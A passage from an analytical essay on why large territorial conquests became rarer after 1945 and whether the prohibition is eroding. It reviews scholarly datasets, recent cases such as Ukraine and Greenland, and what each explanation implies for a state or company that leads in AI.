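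If Altman and Lee are right, automating an army would remove one source of small conquests, soldiers' desire to advance their careers. Politicians would still have reasons to want a visible victory. An AI leader might also find small seizures less risky than Argentina did, because a victim is less likely to fight back against an opponent it cannot hope to defeat.

### One invasion, two counts

Whether the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 counts as a conquest depends on the definition used. The invaders overthrew Saddam Hussein's government, and an American administrator governed the country until June 2004. Fazal classes the occupation as a violent state death because Iraq lost control of its own foreign policy. Under Altman's definition, the invasion was not even an attempted conquest, because the United States did not intend to keep Iraqi territory, so the war is absent from Altman's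 record.

Altman's and Fazal's findings are consistent because Altman studies how often states try to take land, while Fazal studies how often states lose their independence. Fazal's question is closer to what people fear from a state or company that leads in AI and has little use for land.

Even so, Fazal's definition requires a formal loss of control over foreign policy. When the Soviet Union invaded Hungary in 1956, it installed a friendlier government but claimed no Hungarian land. Fazal treats this as interference that left borders unchanged, and she says that a Russian puppet government in Ukraine would likewise not challenge the norm against conquest as such. Both counts could therefore miss a state or company that leads in AI and dictates another country's decisions while leaving its government formally in charge. The fall in conquest is not evidence that this kind of domination has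 become rarer.

### What the counts agree on

Zacher, Fazal, Hathaway and Shapiro, and Altman all find that the largest conquests became much rarer after 1945. The errors in their methods differ too much to account for this agreement. Zacher's share is sensitive to how many minor wars he includes, but minor wars hardly affect Fazal's count of dead states. Colonial expansion inflates the fall in conquered area that Hathaway and Shapiro report, but Altman finds the same change in data that begin in 1918, after most of that expansion was over.

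None of these studies finds that states stopped using force over land. The disagreement is mainly about small seizures, which earlier researchers often missed and which barely affect counts of dead states or conquered area. Russia's attempt to take large parts of Ukraine is a recent exception to the decline in large conquests, but only Altman's data include the full-scale invasion of 2022.

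## Did the prohibition cause the decline?

Scholars have offered four main explanations for the decline of large conquests. States may have obeyed the prohibition, war may have become too damaging to the states that start it, nuclear weapons and American alliances may have deterred attackers, or conquest may have stopped being profitable. Several of these could be true at once, but they lead to different expectations about an AI leader, because a large lead in AI could make conquest less damaging to the conqueror without changing what anyone believes about conquest.

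### The case for the norm

Zacher attributes the decline to the territorial integrity norm. He thinks the norm emerged between 1919 and 1945, gained broad acceptance by the mid-1970s and has grown stronger since, as outside states have stepped in to stop attackers from keeping land. He found no major case of successful conquest between 1976 and 2000.

*Territorial Integrity Treaties, Uti Possidetis, and Armed Conflict over Territory* (Hensel, Allison and Khanani 2006) summarises Zacher's explanation of why states adopted the norm against conquest. Western democracies promoted it because they associated territorial ambition with the two world wars and because liberal ideas favoured self-determination. Non-democratic governments accepted it because the advantages and disadvantages of taking land had changed. So even in Zacher's account, only some of the states that respect borders do so from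 conviction.

Fazal also credits the norm but, according to The Weaker Party, she thinks American enforcement after 1945 helped to make conquest taboo. In an essay on Russia's invasion of Ukraine, she added that the norm had largely removed a main cause of war, so wars over borders became less common.

Hathaway and Shapiro attribute the decline to the 1928 Pact, which outlawed war. They argue that while war was a lawful way to settle disputes, the winner gained lawful title to the land it took. Once states had renounced war, they had no reason to recognise such titles. Germany, Italy and Japan signed the Pact and then conquered much of Europe and Asia, so signing it did not restrain them. Hathaway and Shapiro reply that the Allies reversed most of those conquests after the war instead of keeping the land.

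The settlement of 1945 is some of the best evidence for the norm. Britain, France and the United States mostly refused to take land from the defeated Axis powers, while the Soviet Union took a lot. American troops occupied Japan and part of Germany, and no other country had atomic weapons, so annexing territory would have required little extra fighting. The difficulty of conquest therefore does not explain American restraint. Self-interest might, since the United States got military bases and friendly governments without annexing either country. It also governed Okinawa until 1972.

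*The Vanishing Peace*, a doctoral dissertation from the University of California San Diego, tests the norm through its side effects. If the norm discourages annexation, a victor's threat to annex land is weaker, and the loser has less reason to sign the land away. Signing also becomes riskier, because a loser that gives up land by treaty cannot retake it later without violating the norm. Peace treaties should therefore become rarer, and fewer than a third of wars between states since the Second World War have ended in one.

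The dissertation covers all wars between states from 1816 to 2007. It finds that since 1919, states whose border was settled before the fighting have been more likely to sign a peace agreement, and have signed sooner, than states whose border was disputed. Before 1919, a settled border made an agreement less likely. A separate test of neighbouring states from 1816 to 2001 found that, as the norm strengthened, neighbours with settled borders became far less likely to go to war than similar neighbours with disputed borders.

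A general rise in the cost of war would not obviously produce that reversal, because it would affect states with settled and disputed borders alike. The result is good evidence that the norm changed states' behavior, but it does not show how much of the decline in conquest the norm caused.

### Less war, so less conquest

In *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, Altman argues, contrary to Fazal, that the change in conquest is a symptom of war's decline and not its cause. His main evidence is that small seizures did not become rarer. The norm forbids taking an islet as well as a province, so if states were obeying it, both kinds of seizure should have declined. He concludes that states avoid aggression likely to start a war, but not border changes as such. In his view, most of the earlier evidence that the norm suppressed conquest or war does not hold up when tested against his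 fuller data.

A defender of the norm can reply that people break most rules more readily in small ways. Seizing an empty reef causes little outrage, so a norm could fail to prevent it and still stop governments from conquering a neighbour. Altman's evidence is strong against the claim that states treat all foreign land as off limits, but weaker against the claim that most governments never seriously consider conquering a whole country.

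His finding is also consistent with different explanations of the decline in war. War may have declined because weapons became more destructive or because states outlawed it. If outlawing war caused the decline, then a rule did reduce conquest, but it was the rule against war rather than the rule against taking land. An AI leader that could take territory without a war might not feel bound by that rule.

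### Nuclear weapons and American protection

Nuclear weapons and alliances with the United States increase the losses an attacker should expect. Several of the largest attempts at conquest since 1945 fit this explanation for the decline. South Korea in 1950, Kuwait in 1990 and Ukraine in 2022 had no defence treaty with the United States when their neighbours invaded. South Korea signed one in 1953, and North Korea has not launched another full-scale invasion. South Vietnam fell in 1975, two years after American combat troops left.

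Nuclear deterrence has not prevented small seizures. Argentina took the Falklands from Britain and Pakistan took the Kargil posts from India, presumably because neither expected a nuclear response over such places. Nuclear weapons and American guarantees also don't explain why borders have been stable in much of Africa, where most states have had neither. Weak armies and African governments' agreement to keep the colonial borders may be part of the reason.

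This explanation overlaps with Fazal's, because a norm that depends on American enforcement is partly a form of American deterrence. Such a norm could fail if the United States lost the power or the will to enforce it.

### Does conquest still pay?

A ruler who conquered farmland or a mine gained most of its value. But in an advanced economy, much of the value lies in skills, trade and research. Skilled people can flee or work badly, and factories may stand idle without foreign parts. The political scientist Stephen Brooks argues in *Producing Security* that multinational companies have spread production across so many countries that an invader would capture only fragments of it.

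Peter Liberman's *Does Conquest Pay?* is the best-known reply. Liberman studied how conquerors treated industrial societies, including Nazi Germany in Western Europe, Japan in its Asian empire and the Soviet Union in Eastern Europe. He found that ruthless conquerors could extract a great deal, because industrial societies produce far more than their people need to survive and most people keep working when the alternative is prison or death. Modern transport and communications also help an occupier control a population.

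Liberman's cases show that industrialisation alone did not make conquest unprofitable. But they come from economies built on coal, steel and manufacturing, so they don't show how well a conqueror could exploit one based on software and finance.

Altman and Lee found that profit also explains little about the seizures since 1945. Their evidence is not conclusive, because owners guard valuable land better, which would push attackers towards poorer places even if they cared about profit.

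### Do treaties against conquest work?

Hensel and his co-authors measured the norm through treaties with at least five members, and distinguished two kinds of pledge. Some treaties, such as the League Covenant and the UN Charter, forbid taking territory by force but allow peaceful changes. Others, such as the 1963 Charter of the Organization of African Unity, contain a general pledge to respect members' territory, not just to refrain from taking it by force. African leaders feared that a challenge to one border would invite challenges to nearly all of them, because colonial borders often cut across ethnic groups.

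In their 2006 paper, Hensel and colleagues found that general pledges were associated with less intense conflict over territory. Bans on forcible change alone were not, and were associated with more low-level conflict. A version published in 2009 found that support for the norm across the international system predicted a fall in violence better than whether the two rivals had signed such treaties themselves. Hensel and Frederick take this as a sign that the norm works more through international pressure than through the commitment of the states most likely to fight.

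Bans on forcible conquest probably do not cause conflict. They first spread between the world wars, when territorial disputes were at their worst, and states that fear an attack have more reason to sign them. Timing also weakens the evidence that general pledges made borders safer, because these pledges have spread mainly since the 1960s, along with trade and many other changes that could have had the same effect.

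Hensel and Frederick later applied the same measures to their data on territorial claims. New claims became less common as general pledges spread, and existing claims were less likely to end in conquest or a successful military threat. In their logit model of the second effect, which relates each factor to the odds of an outcome, the coefficient for each general pledge that two rivals shared was −1.07. Each shared pledge therefore went with a fall of about two-thirds in the odds that a claim would end by force in a given year (e^(−1.07) ≈ 0.34).

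That estimate accounts for the importance of the land, recent fighting and the rivals' relative strength, but it does not rule out that rivals on better terms sign more treaties together. The norm had no consistent effect on whether disputes turned deadly, and it did not make peaceful settlements more likely.

The same model's estimates imply that a challenger with nearly all of the two rivals' combined capabilities had a little over twice an evenly matched challenger's odds of ending its claim by force. An AI leader would be at the strong end of that scale, whatever treaties it had signed. No claim in the data ended by force while both governments were democracies.

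### Does condemnation deter conquerors?

*International Responses to Territorial Conquest* (2009), a paper for the American Society of International Law, examined how the world reacted to each completed conquest since the UN Charter took effect. It found close to 20, depending on what counts as a conquest. The UN Security Council or General Assembly passed a resolution condemning the conquest in fewer than a third of cases, and open acceptance was about as common as condemnation. Other states came to accept even the conquest of whole countries, Tibet and South Vietnam. The paper concludes that the prospect of condemnation and non-recognition is unlikely to have much influence on a government's decision to conquer.

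The results were preliminary, and with so few cases, reclassifying two or three could change the proportions noticeably. More seriously, the study covers only conquests that happened. If some governments abandoned their plans because they expected fierce condemnation, those cases are missing from the data, and the conquests that remain are the ones whose planners expected a mild reaction. The paper does show that conquerors have often had good reason to expect one.

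### Which states became safer?

Political scientists who credit the norm with the decline in conquest often point out that states stopped dying after 1945. Lemke tests that claim for both recognised states and unrecognised territorial contenders in *The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States*, a chapter of *How States Die* (2025).

Lemke studied only the developing world and found that death became less likely after 1945 for contenders but not for recognised sovereign states. He calls this anomalous, because a norm between sovereign states should protect sovereign states first. The earlier finding that states became safer after 1945 does not hold in the developing world alone.

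This counts against the simplest version of the norm explanation, in which one rule made every recognised state safer. If the improvement for sovereign states was mostly in rich countries, American alliances, nuclear weapons and changes in advanced economies become more plausible causes, because they all affected rich countries most.

Another possible explanation for the result is that the few developing countries that had won recognition before 1945 were already the hardest to conquer, which would leave less room for improvement. Meanwhile, the empires had been destroying contenders in large numbers until colonial expansion ended. According to PRIO's note on the book, Lemke's findings are closer to the idea of an international society with shared rules than to realism, the theory that states mainly follow power and security. The data can therefore support a norm against colonial conquest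 while casting doubt on the usual account of sovereign states.

### What citizens will accept

If a state or company that leads in AI is too strong to punish, the conviction that conquest is wrong matters more than treaties. Surveys can show whether ordinary people object to conquest when it would benefit their own country.

Israel seized Syrian territory after the Assad government collapsed in December 2024. In a survey experiment about that territory, reported in *Contemplating Conquest* (2026), Cavari, Efrat and Yair found that Israelis were more willing to support military control than civilian settlement or annexation. The researchers take this as an encouraging sign that the norm against conquest constrains people, since a temporary occupation can be lawful while settlement and annexation are not.

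In an opinion article for The Jerusalem Post, a research fellow at Reichman University in Israel described a separate survey of 811 Israelis from January 2025. Among Jewish respondents, 63% favoured a permanent military presence in the Syrian Golan and Mount Hermon areas, and 32% favoured settlements there. Across the three areas outside Israel's borders that the survey covered, support among Arab citizens was 17% for a permanent military presence and 5% for settlement. The article concludes that large parts of the Jewish public do not accept the norm against conquest.

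The 31-point gap between support for a military presence and support for settlement is weak evidence of respect for the law. Settlements are expensive to guard and the security argument for them is less convincing, so someone indifferent to international law could give the same answers. The war may also have raised support for holding land. A 2026 poll commissioned by JCFA, an Israeli policy institute, still found 60% in favour of keeping security control of the areas in Syria.

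Evidence from the United States suggests that people apply legal and moral limits to the use of force without being prompted. Dill and Schubiger, in *Attitudes toward the Use of Force* (2021), presented 3,000 Americans with a hypothetical war. They varied its cause and the features of attacks and strategies, such as the target, the expected deaths and the contribution to victory. This let them see what people would give up when law, morality and military advantage conflicted.

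Respondents preferred military targets to civilian ones and wanted to keep foreign civilian deaths low, as international law requires, although nobody had told them that the law was relevant. They supported a war more when its cause was just, but the cause did not change how they judged particular methods of fighting. The law also separates these two questions. Their wish to win did not override their other concerns. Only their wish to avoid American military deaths outweighed legal limits when the two conflicted.

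An army of machines would remove that conflict, because no American soldiers would be at risk. Legal limits on how to fight might then have more influence, but the public would also lose one of its main reasons to oppose a war. A bloodless conquest would not go against the preferences about civilian deaths that Dill and Schubiger measured. Their experiment tested rules about how to fight, so it doesn't show whether Americans would object to the conquest itself.

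*A Matter of Principle* (Dill, Myers and Schubiger, 2025) addresses that question more directly. Its experiment varied whether the local population consented to an American military intervention, along with other features of the mission. Consent increased support. It did so even when the mission was cheap and likely to succeed, according to a summary, also titled *A Matter of Principle* (2026), from ELAC, an Oxford institute that studies ethics and armed conflict. This is the best evidence here for a restraint that does not depend on cost. The finding also gives governments a reason to claim that the locals welcome their troops, as American officials regularly do.

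Americans also oppose conquest when pollsters ask about it directly. In a January 2026 survey by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs (2026), 85% opposed invading Greenland to make it part of the United States. Majorities in both main parties opposed using force to expand American territory. Greenland has fewer than 60,000 people and no army of its own, so most respondents were probably not thinking of heavy American casualties. Some may have been thinking of damage to NATO, since Greenland belongs to Denmark, an American ally.

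### What each explanation predicts about an AI leader

AI could let a leader conquer a country quickly and with few losses, disable its defences without killing anyone, and profit more from what it takes. The table gives the prediction that follows from each explanation. The norm has two rows because people may obey it from conviction or from fear of how other states would react.

| Why conquest declined | If AI makes it cheap | If AI makes it bloodless | If AI makes it more profitable |
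|---|---|---|---|
| People think conquest is wrong | Restraint holds | Restraint holds, unless people object mainly to the killing | Restraint holds, under more temptation |
| Other states punish conquest or refuse to recognise it | Restraint weakens if the leader no longer fears them | Restraint weakens if there is less outrage | Restraint weakens if the gains exceed the penalties |
| War is too costly | Large conquests return | Large conquests return if victims do not fight back | Attempts increase where the risk of war is low |
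| Nuclear weapons and alliances deter attackers | Restraint holds only where deterrence still works | Restraint weakens if the leader can disable the deterrent | Attempts increase against unprotected states |
| Conquest does not pay | Restraint weakens, because a smaller gain is enough | Restraint weakens, because less is destroyed | Restraint largely disappears |

Altman's explanation is the clearest warning about AI. If fear of war has held states back, the small seizures that never stopped suggest that states take territory when they don't expect a war to follow. An AI leader that could disable an army without bloodshed might then be able to seize a capital city as safely as states seize empty islets today.

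If American protection explains the decline in conquest, what that implies for AI depends on which country leads. If the United States leads, the country that did most to enforce the norm would also be the one that needs restraining, and its allies would have to rely on its goodwill. If China leads, the safety of America's allies would depend on whether American forces, including nuclear weapons, could still deter China.

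AI could make conquest more or less profitable. If AI systems and robots could do most skilled work, a conqueror would no longer need engineers and scientists to cooperate. AI surveillance would also make it cheaper to run the kind of repression that Liberman's conquerors relied on. Chip factories, mineral deposits and sites with plentiful electricity could become more valuable. But a leader whose economy was growing very fast at home might decide that seizing foreign land wasn't worth its attention, especially if it could buy what it needed.

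Conviction is the only restraint in the table that does not depend on cost, profit or the strength of other states. The surveys give some reason to think it exists, at least among Americans. But they sampled the general public, and the decision to conquer might rest with a few officials or company executives whose views could be quite different. The Israeli results also suggest that people who reject annexation may still support holding foreign land indefinitely. An AI leader could therefore respect its citizens' objection to conquest and still keep control of another country.

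## Is the prohibition losing its hold?

Most governments still vote against annexation, but the prohibition seems to restrain the most powerful states less than it did before 2014. Russia has annexed parts of Ukraine. The United States has recognised two friendly states' claims to land they took by force, and in January 2026 its president threatened to seize Greenland from an ally. China has declined to condemn Russia. The United States and China are ahead in AI, so their conduct is better evidence than other governments' votes of how a future AI leader would behave.

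### The votes on Crimea and Ukraine

Russian troops took control of Crimea, a Ukrainian peninsula, in early 2014, and Russia annexed it within weeks. Russia claimed that local officials had invited its troops and that a referendum proved the inhabitants' consent. It vetoed a resolution in the Security Council, so the matter went to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. The Assembly voted 100 to 11, with 58 abstentions, to call on states not to recognise any change in Crimea's status. Several governments also imposed sanctions. Russia kept the peninsula and later used it as a base for its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

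In October 2022, eight months into the full-scale invasion, the UN General Assembly condemned Russia's attempt to annex four more regions by 143 votes to 5, with 35 abstentions. Counting abstentions, the share of states in favour had risen to 78%, from 59% in the earlier vote on Crimea. This suggests that most governments had not been losing interest in the rule. But the second invasion was also far bloodier, which may have won over governments that objected more to the war than to the annexation.

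Far fewer states were willing to punish Russia. Those that did imposed some of the broadest sanctions ever adopted without a Security Council order. The United States armed Ukraine, and almost all the other suppliers were its close allies. Kenya's delegate defended inherited borders in the Security Council, but few governments outside the American alliance system imposed sanctions. Brunk and Hakimi, the lawyers who treat the annexation ban as a separate rule, conclude that most states thought Russia was wrong but did not think the rule was worth the effort of upholding.

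China abstained in both votes, although it had long been one of the main defenders of territorial integrity. Some Chinese scholars now describe that principle as one of twelve that China must balance. In 2023 China's ambassador to France questioned whether the former Soviet republics had effective status in international law, and Beijing distanced itself from him. China still benefits from the principle because it regards Taiwan as its own territory and any foreign support for the island's independence as a violation. It can therefore endorse the ban on conquest and still claim a right to take Taiwan.

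American policy changed in 2025. On the third anniversary of the invasion, the United States joined Russia in voting against a General Assembly resolution supporting Ukraine's territorial integrity, which passed with only 93 votes in favour. In 2022, 143 states had voted to condemn Russia's annexations. The drop is weak evidence of what states now think of annexation, because the 2025 resolution dealt with the whole war and came as Washington was opening talks with Moscow. But the American vote suggests that the United States will set the norm aside when it wants a deal.

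### Ukraine in December 2026

Russia holds about a fifth of Ukraine, according to a Reuters figure in Soha's Vietnamese article *Nga*. Russian and Ukrainian negotiators met with American mediators in Abu Dhabi in November but did not agree on territory. Al-Monitor's *Russia's negotiator on Ukraine rejects option of territorial swaps with Kyiv* (2026) reports that Moscow ruled out any exchange of land. Ukraine has offered to stop fighting along the current front line. On 3 December there was still no settlement. Marco Rubio, the American Secretary of State, had reportedly told NATO diplomats that Russia was not serious about peace (Hyatt, 2026, *Marco Rubio casts doubt on Russian seriousness in peace talks, WSJ reports*).

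The main dispute is over Donbas, which consists of the eastern Ukrainian regions of Donetsk and Luhansk. The Irish Times' *Donald Trump shelves plans for business deals with Russia* (2026) reports that Vladimir Putin is prepared to end the offensive if Ukraine surrenders all of Donbas, which Volodymyr Zelensky has repeatedly refused to do. Russia has failed to capture about 5,180 square kilometres of it, an area twice the size of Luxembourg.

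American envoys suggested a way round this, according to Gândul's *Discuțiile de pace de la Abu Dhabi bat pasul pe loc*, a Romanian account of reporting by The Telegraph. Ukraine would redraw the administrative boundaries of Donetsk and Luhansk to exclude the cities it still holds, and Russia could then announce that it had conquered all of both regions. Ukraine rejected the idea, and a Ukrainian source said Ukraine would never recognise Russian control in law or in practice.

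Other American proposals have offered Russia more. Under a plan from November 2025, the United States would have recognised Crimea, Donetsk and Luhansk as Russian in practice, though not in law. Meduza's *The U.S. proposes a demilitarized zone in Donbas* (2026) describes a later outline, reported in October, that would give Russia lighter sanctions and a partial return to normal relations with the West.

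These terms would damage the prohibition to different degrees. A ceasefire along the front line would leave Russia with land but no accepted title to it. If Ukraine also withdrew from the rest of Donbas, Russia would gain by threats land that its army had failed to take. Recognition by other states would do the most harm, because it would give Russia the title as well. A treaty that Ukraine signed under such pressure would probably be void, but that would matter little in practice if most governments treated it as valid.

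### Recognition after half a century

The United States had already recognised two territorial gains that other states had made by force. In March 2019 it accepted Israeli sovereignty over the Golan Heights, 52 years after Israel took them from Syria. In December 2020 it accepted Moroccan sovereignty over Western Sahara, a former Spanish colony that Morocco had begun to take over 45 years earlier. The International Court of Justice had advised in 1975 that Morocco's historic ties did not give it sovereignty there. It had also advised that the inhabitants should freely express their wishes, but they have never had a referendum.

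Brunk and Hakimi argue that both American decisions broke the duty of non-recognition. No other major power followed the United States on the Golan. But more than two dozen Arab and African states opened consulates in Western Sahara between 2019 and 2021, which implied that they accepted Moroccan rule. In October 2025 the Security Council backed talks based on Morocco's plan for the territory to govern itself under Moroccan sovereignty, and no member voted against it.

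One likely reason for the difference is that the Golan belongs to a UN member, while Western Sahara never became a widely recognised state. Morocco also had decades to wear down resistance and win support from other governments. An AI leader strong enough to hold a territory indefinitely could wait just as long, and might win that support sooner if other governments depended on its technology.

### What happened over Greenland

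Greenland governs itself within the Kingdom of Denmark. In January 2026 Donald Trump threatened to take it by force and announced extra tariffs on eight European countries that opposed him, according to Outlook India's *Denmark Rejects Trump's Claim US Has Secured Greenland, Says Island Remains Danish*. France's president suggested retaliatory tariffs, and the European Union discussed further economic measures. Later that month Trump ruled out force and dropped the tariffs.

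On 22 September Trump signed an agreement with the prime ministers of Denmark and Greenland. It expands an existing American space base and identifies two more sites for American forces, according to Hindustan Times' *'Trump hasn't got Greenland'*. Focus.ua's *Трамп заявил о контроле над Гренландией*, a Ukrainian account, adds that states outside NATO may not keep troops in Greenland without the parties' consent. The agreement also restricts foreign investment in sensitive industries, including mining, and has no end date.

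Trump presented the agreement as a lasting gain (CBS News, *Trump says he's struck deal to give U.S. "permanent control over security"*), and in November he told reporters that "we got Greenland". Danish officials denied this and pointed out that the agreement affirms Danish sovereignty and the Greenlanders' right to self-determination. Greenland's parliament approved it with 16 votes in favour and 7 abstentions, according to RadarOnline's *Denmark Fires Back at Donald Trump Over 'We Got Greenland' Claim* (2026), and Denmark's parliament approved it unanimously.

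The US threat over Greenland probably violated Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, regardless of the outcome. The outcome itself could be evidence that the prohibition still holds or that it is weakening. The United States did not annex Greenland, and its president had to settle for terms that an ally could accept. But he obtained wider military access after threatening that ally, and it is hard to know whether Denmark would have agreed to as much if he had only asked.

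It is also unclear what held Trump back from taking Greenland by force. Most Americans opposed an invasion, and Europe was preparing to retaliate. The United States also already had a base there under a 1951 defence agreement, and a government that can get nearly everything it wants without owning a territory has little reason to break the rule against seizing it.

### Venezuela, Syria and the West Bank

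On 3 January 2026, American forces attacked targets in and around Caracas, captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and flew him to New York to face drug charges. Trump said the United States would run the country for a time. The United States claimed no Venezuelan land, and Maduro's vice-president became acting president. American officials described the raid as law enforcement, but Article 2(4) makes no exception for arresting a president.

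The raid on Venezuela is weak evidence that the norm against conquest has declined. The United States removed Panama's ruler in much the same way in 1989, when the norm was supposedly at its strongest. States have long treated regime change as a lesser offence than annexation, and the Venezuelan case suggests they still do.

Israel's conduct in Syria comes closer to conquest. In December 2024, Israel moved troops beyond the Golan Heights. It called the move temporary, but an occupation with no end date can become annexation even if it is never declared.

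In July 2024 the International Court of Justice advised that Israeli policies in the West Bank, which Israel has held since 1967, amounted to annexing large parts of the territory, and that Israel's continued presence was unlawful. Two months later the General Assembly voted 124 to 14, with 43 abstentions, to demand that Israel leave within a year, which it did not do. Brunk and Hakimi are less sure that the word "annexation" fits, because Palestine was arguably neither a state nor a listed colony when the occupation began, but they agree that Israel has violated the Palestinians' right to self-determination.

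In September 2025 Trump said he would not allow Israel to annex the West Bank, but he did not demand that Israel give up control of it. He apparently thought the formal claim to the land, rather than continued control, would provoke other governments. The United States has itself stopped short of annexation since 2025, though it has threatened an ally's territory and captured a foreign president.

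### Collapse, erosion or a change in the rule?

Hathaway and Shapiro (2025), in *Might Unmakes Right*, take the gravest view of these events, describing a collapse of the norms against force in general and pointing to Trump's threats to take territory. They argue that other states must act together to reaffirm the ban to avoid a return to frequent war. An American threat does more damage than the same threat from a weaker state, because many countries rely on the United States to punish conquerors. But "collapse" overstates what happened over Greenland, where the threat ended in an agreement that left the island Danish.

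Fazal worries more about what a conqueror gets to keep. In a 2025 essay, whose opening passage also appears in RealClearWorld's *Conquest Is Back*, she calls Russia's attempt to capture a whole country an outlier. But she warns that if Russia keeps parts of Ukraine, other powers may be more tempted to fight for land, especially if the transfer wins international recognition. Partial land grabs never stopped, as Altman's record of small seizures shows, so Fazal's argument has to be about the size of the seizure. The four regions Russia claimed in 2022 are home to millions of people.

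Brunk and Hakimi also speak of erosion, but they give more weight to what other states accept. They see little sign that governments have changed their minds about annexation. Instead, they think the rule has become tied to a contest over American dominance. Countries that resent this dominance hesitate to defend Ukraine because doing so looks like taking the American side. American recognition of Israeli sovereignty over the Golan and Moroccan sovereignty over Western Sahara made this worse, because it let Russia's defenders easily accuse the United States of hypocrisy.

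Goettlich (2025), in *Territorial Integrity As an Etiquette of Thieves*, expects some limits on conquest to survive even if the prohibition is no longer absolute, much as European empires observed limits on taking one another's colonies in the nineteenth century. Governments might come to treat territorial integrity as one important principle among several, so that a conqueror would need a reason others found respectable. Russia could invoke the self-determination of Russian speakers to claim Donbas, but would struggle to make the same case for Mongolia, where few Russians live.

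Goettlich is partly replying to Brunk and Hakimi, who argue that Russia's position has no limiting principle and would let any state with a historical grievance go to war over its borders. He thinks they pay too little attention to the arguments Russian diplomats make abroad, which appeal to ideals other governments share. He considers those arguments more persuasive outside the West than Western lawyers assume, though he does not find them sound.

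A looser rule could still permit many uses of force. Azerbaijan used force in 2020 and 2023 to retake Nagorno-Karabakh and the surrounding districts. Armenian forces had held them since the 1990s, although other states regarded them as Azerbaijani. Azerbaijani and Turkish officials defended force as an acceptable way to recover land that another state had taken unlawfully. That sounds reasonable in this case, where legal title was clear, but many governments believe that some of their neighbours' land is rightfully theirs and could make the same argument.

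Greenland is a harder case for Goettlich, who wrote in November 2025 that nobody could credibly use Ukraine as a precedent for an American conquest of the island. Two months later, Trump threatened to use force there, citing national security rather than self-determination (Sutherland, 2026, *Understanding Trump's Deal With Denmark*). A conqueror can invoke self-determination only where it can claim that the people want to join it. The security justification has no such limit, and an AI leader could use it to justify seizing a chip factory, a mineral deposit or a rival's data centre anywhere in the world.

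### What would settle the argument

Large conquests are so rare that counting them will not soon show whether the prohibition is losing its hold. If attempts to take large areas occur independently and average one a decade, about a quarter of decades would see two or more (1 − 2/e ≈ 0.26) even with no change in the norm. How conquerors justify themselves and how other governments treat the land they take can provide evidence sooner.

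| Reading | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Collapse (Hathaway and Shapiro) | Powerful states openly claim land because they can take it | They go on disguising annexation or avoiding it |
| Erosion through unpunished land grabs (Fazal) | States that see Russia keep its gains seize larger areas themselves | Seizures stay small, or Russia's losses put others off |
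| Erosion through recognition (Brunk and Hakimi) | Many states accept Russian title to the occupied regions | Russia keeps the land for decades and almost nobody accepts its title |
| Change in how the rule applies (Goettlich) | Other states accept conquest only where a widely shared principle seems to support it | Other states accept conquest whatever the excuse |

Fazal, Brunk and Hakimi would all expect harm to the prohibition if other states recognised a settlement, so that outcome could not show whose explanation was better. A ceasefire that left Russia in control of the land without recognition would be more informative. If other states then became more willing to seize territory, control without recognition would have been enough to tempt them. If they did not, withholding recognition might have helped, although Russia's losses in the war could also explain their caution.

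Goettlich says that wide recognition of Russia's gains would be the clearest sign that the absolute ban on annexation was eroding. So far the evidence fits erosion or change better than collapse. Russia still claims that the people of the occupied regions chose to join it, which it would not need to do if conquest had become acceptable again. Most governments rejected that claim in the October 2022 vote, but the vote is now four years old and the United States has since changed its policy.

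The war in Ukraine may deter ordinary conquerors more than it would deter an AI leader. Russia has suffered hundreds of thousands of casualties in nearly five years of fighting, and few governments would accept that even if they could keep the land. An AI leader that expected to win in days would learn little from those losses. It would look more closely at how other states treated Russia after the fighting ended. If they lifted sanctions while Russia kept the land, the AI leader could reasonably expect the same treatment.

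## How have powerful states dominated others without annexing them?

Powerful states have controlled others through loans, trade treaties, occupying armies and hand-picked governments, often without annexing any land. A ban on conquest might therefore push states toward these methods instead of ending domination. The nineteenth century is an early test, because European empires conquered much of Asia and Africa while leaving one another's colonies alone.

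### A rule among empires

Goettlich draws on colonial history from 1815 to 1914 to argue that limits on conquest can survive in a looser form. He finds that no European state conquered any part of another's established colonies in that period. European states had fought repeatedly over North America, the Caribbean and India in the eighteenth century.

Goettlich relies partly on a list of wars by the political scientist Kalevi Holsti. Holsti attributes four of the 29 wars between European powers from 1715 to 1814 to competition over colonies, and none of the 18 from 1815 to 1914. Colonies still changed hands, but in an appendix Goettlich traces thirteen recorded transfers between European empires and finds that all of them came about through purchase, exchange or agreement. For example, Denmark sold its Indian trading posts to Britain in 1845, and Spain sold the Caroline and Mariana Islands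 to Germany in 1899.

Spain sold those islands just after losing the Philippines, Puerto Rico and Guam in a war with the United States. Goettlich leaves out that war and Japan's war with Russia in 1904–05, because he places the United States and Japan at the margins of European international society. Leaving them out helps his argument, since they are the two clearest counterexamples. He replies that two exceptions would still be few beside the 44 conquests in Altman's data that took place after 1945 and lasted at least ten years. But this comparison overstates how well the rule held in the nineteenth century, because only about a dozen European empires could have broken it before 1914, while well over a hundred states could have done so since 1945.

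### Panjdeh and Fashoda

To show that a rule was at work, Goettlich examines crises in which empires nearly fought over colonial land. In 1885, Russian troops advancing through Central Asia defeated an Afghan force near Panjdeh. Britain controlled Afghanistan's foreign relations and had promised to defend it, so the attack brought the two empires close to war. Russia had agreed in 1873 not to interfere in Afghanistan, but the agreement defined Afghan territory only vaguely. Russia claimed that Panjdeh lay outside Afghanistan rather than asserting a right of conquest. Its local officers had probably acted without orders. A boundary commission that had begun work the year before continued despite the crisis, and Russia eventually gave up other land to keep Panjdeh.

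In 1898, a small French expedition under Jean-Baptiste Marchand reached Fashoda, on the upper Nile in Sudan. Herbert Kitchener arrived soon afterwards with a much stronger Anglo-Egyptian force, which had just destroyed the Mahdist state that had ruled Sudan. Their governments then argued over who had the better legal claim. France said that Marchand's party amounted to an effective occupation. Britain claimed the land by right of conquest over the Mahdists, and also had Egypt declare that it had never given up its older claim. France withdrew without a fight, and the two countries settled the boundary later.

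Goettlich takes these legal arguments as evidence that each empire thought it wrong to seize the other's territory. Fashoda is the weaker case. It had no agreed border to violate, and Goettlich accepts that France gave way because it was not ready to fight Britain. Panjdeh is ambiguous too, since Russia kept the place it had attacked. But Russia gave up other land in exchange, which a state relying on a right of conquest would not have needed to do.

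### Why the rule held, and whom it left out

Goettlich thinks the rule grew out of the Concert of Europe, in which the great powers managed territorial changes together after defeating Napoleon. Precise colonial borders then made violations easier to identify and more likely to start a war. European governments also believed they were bringing civilisation and commerce to the rest of the world, and a war between colonisers would have damaged both. Small settler populations had another reason to avoid such a war, because it might have encouraged the people they ruled to rebel.

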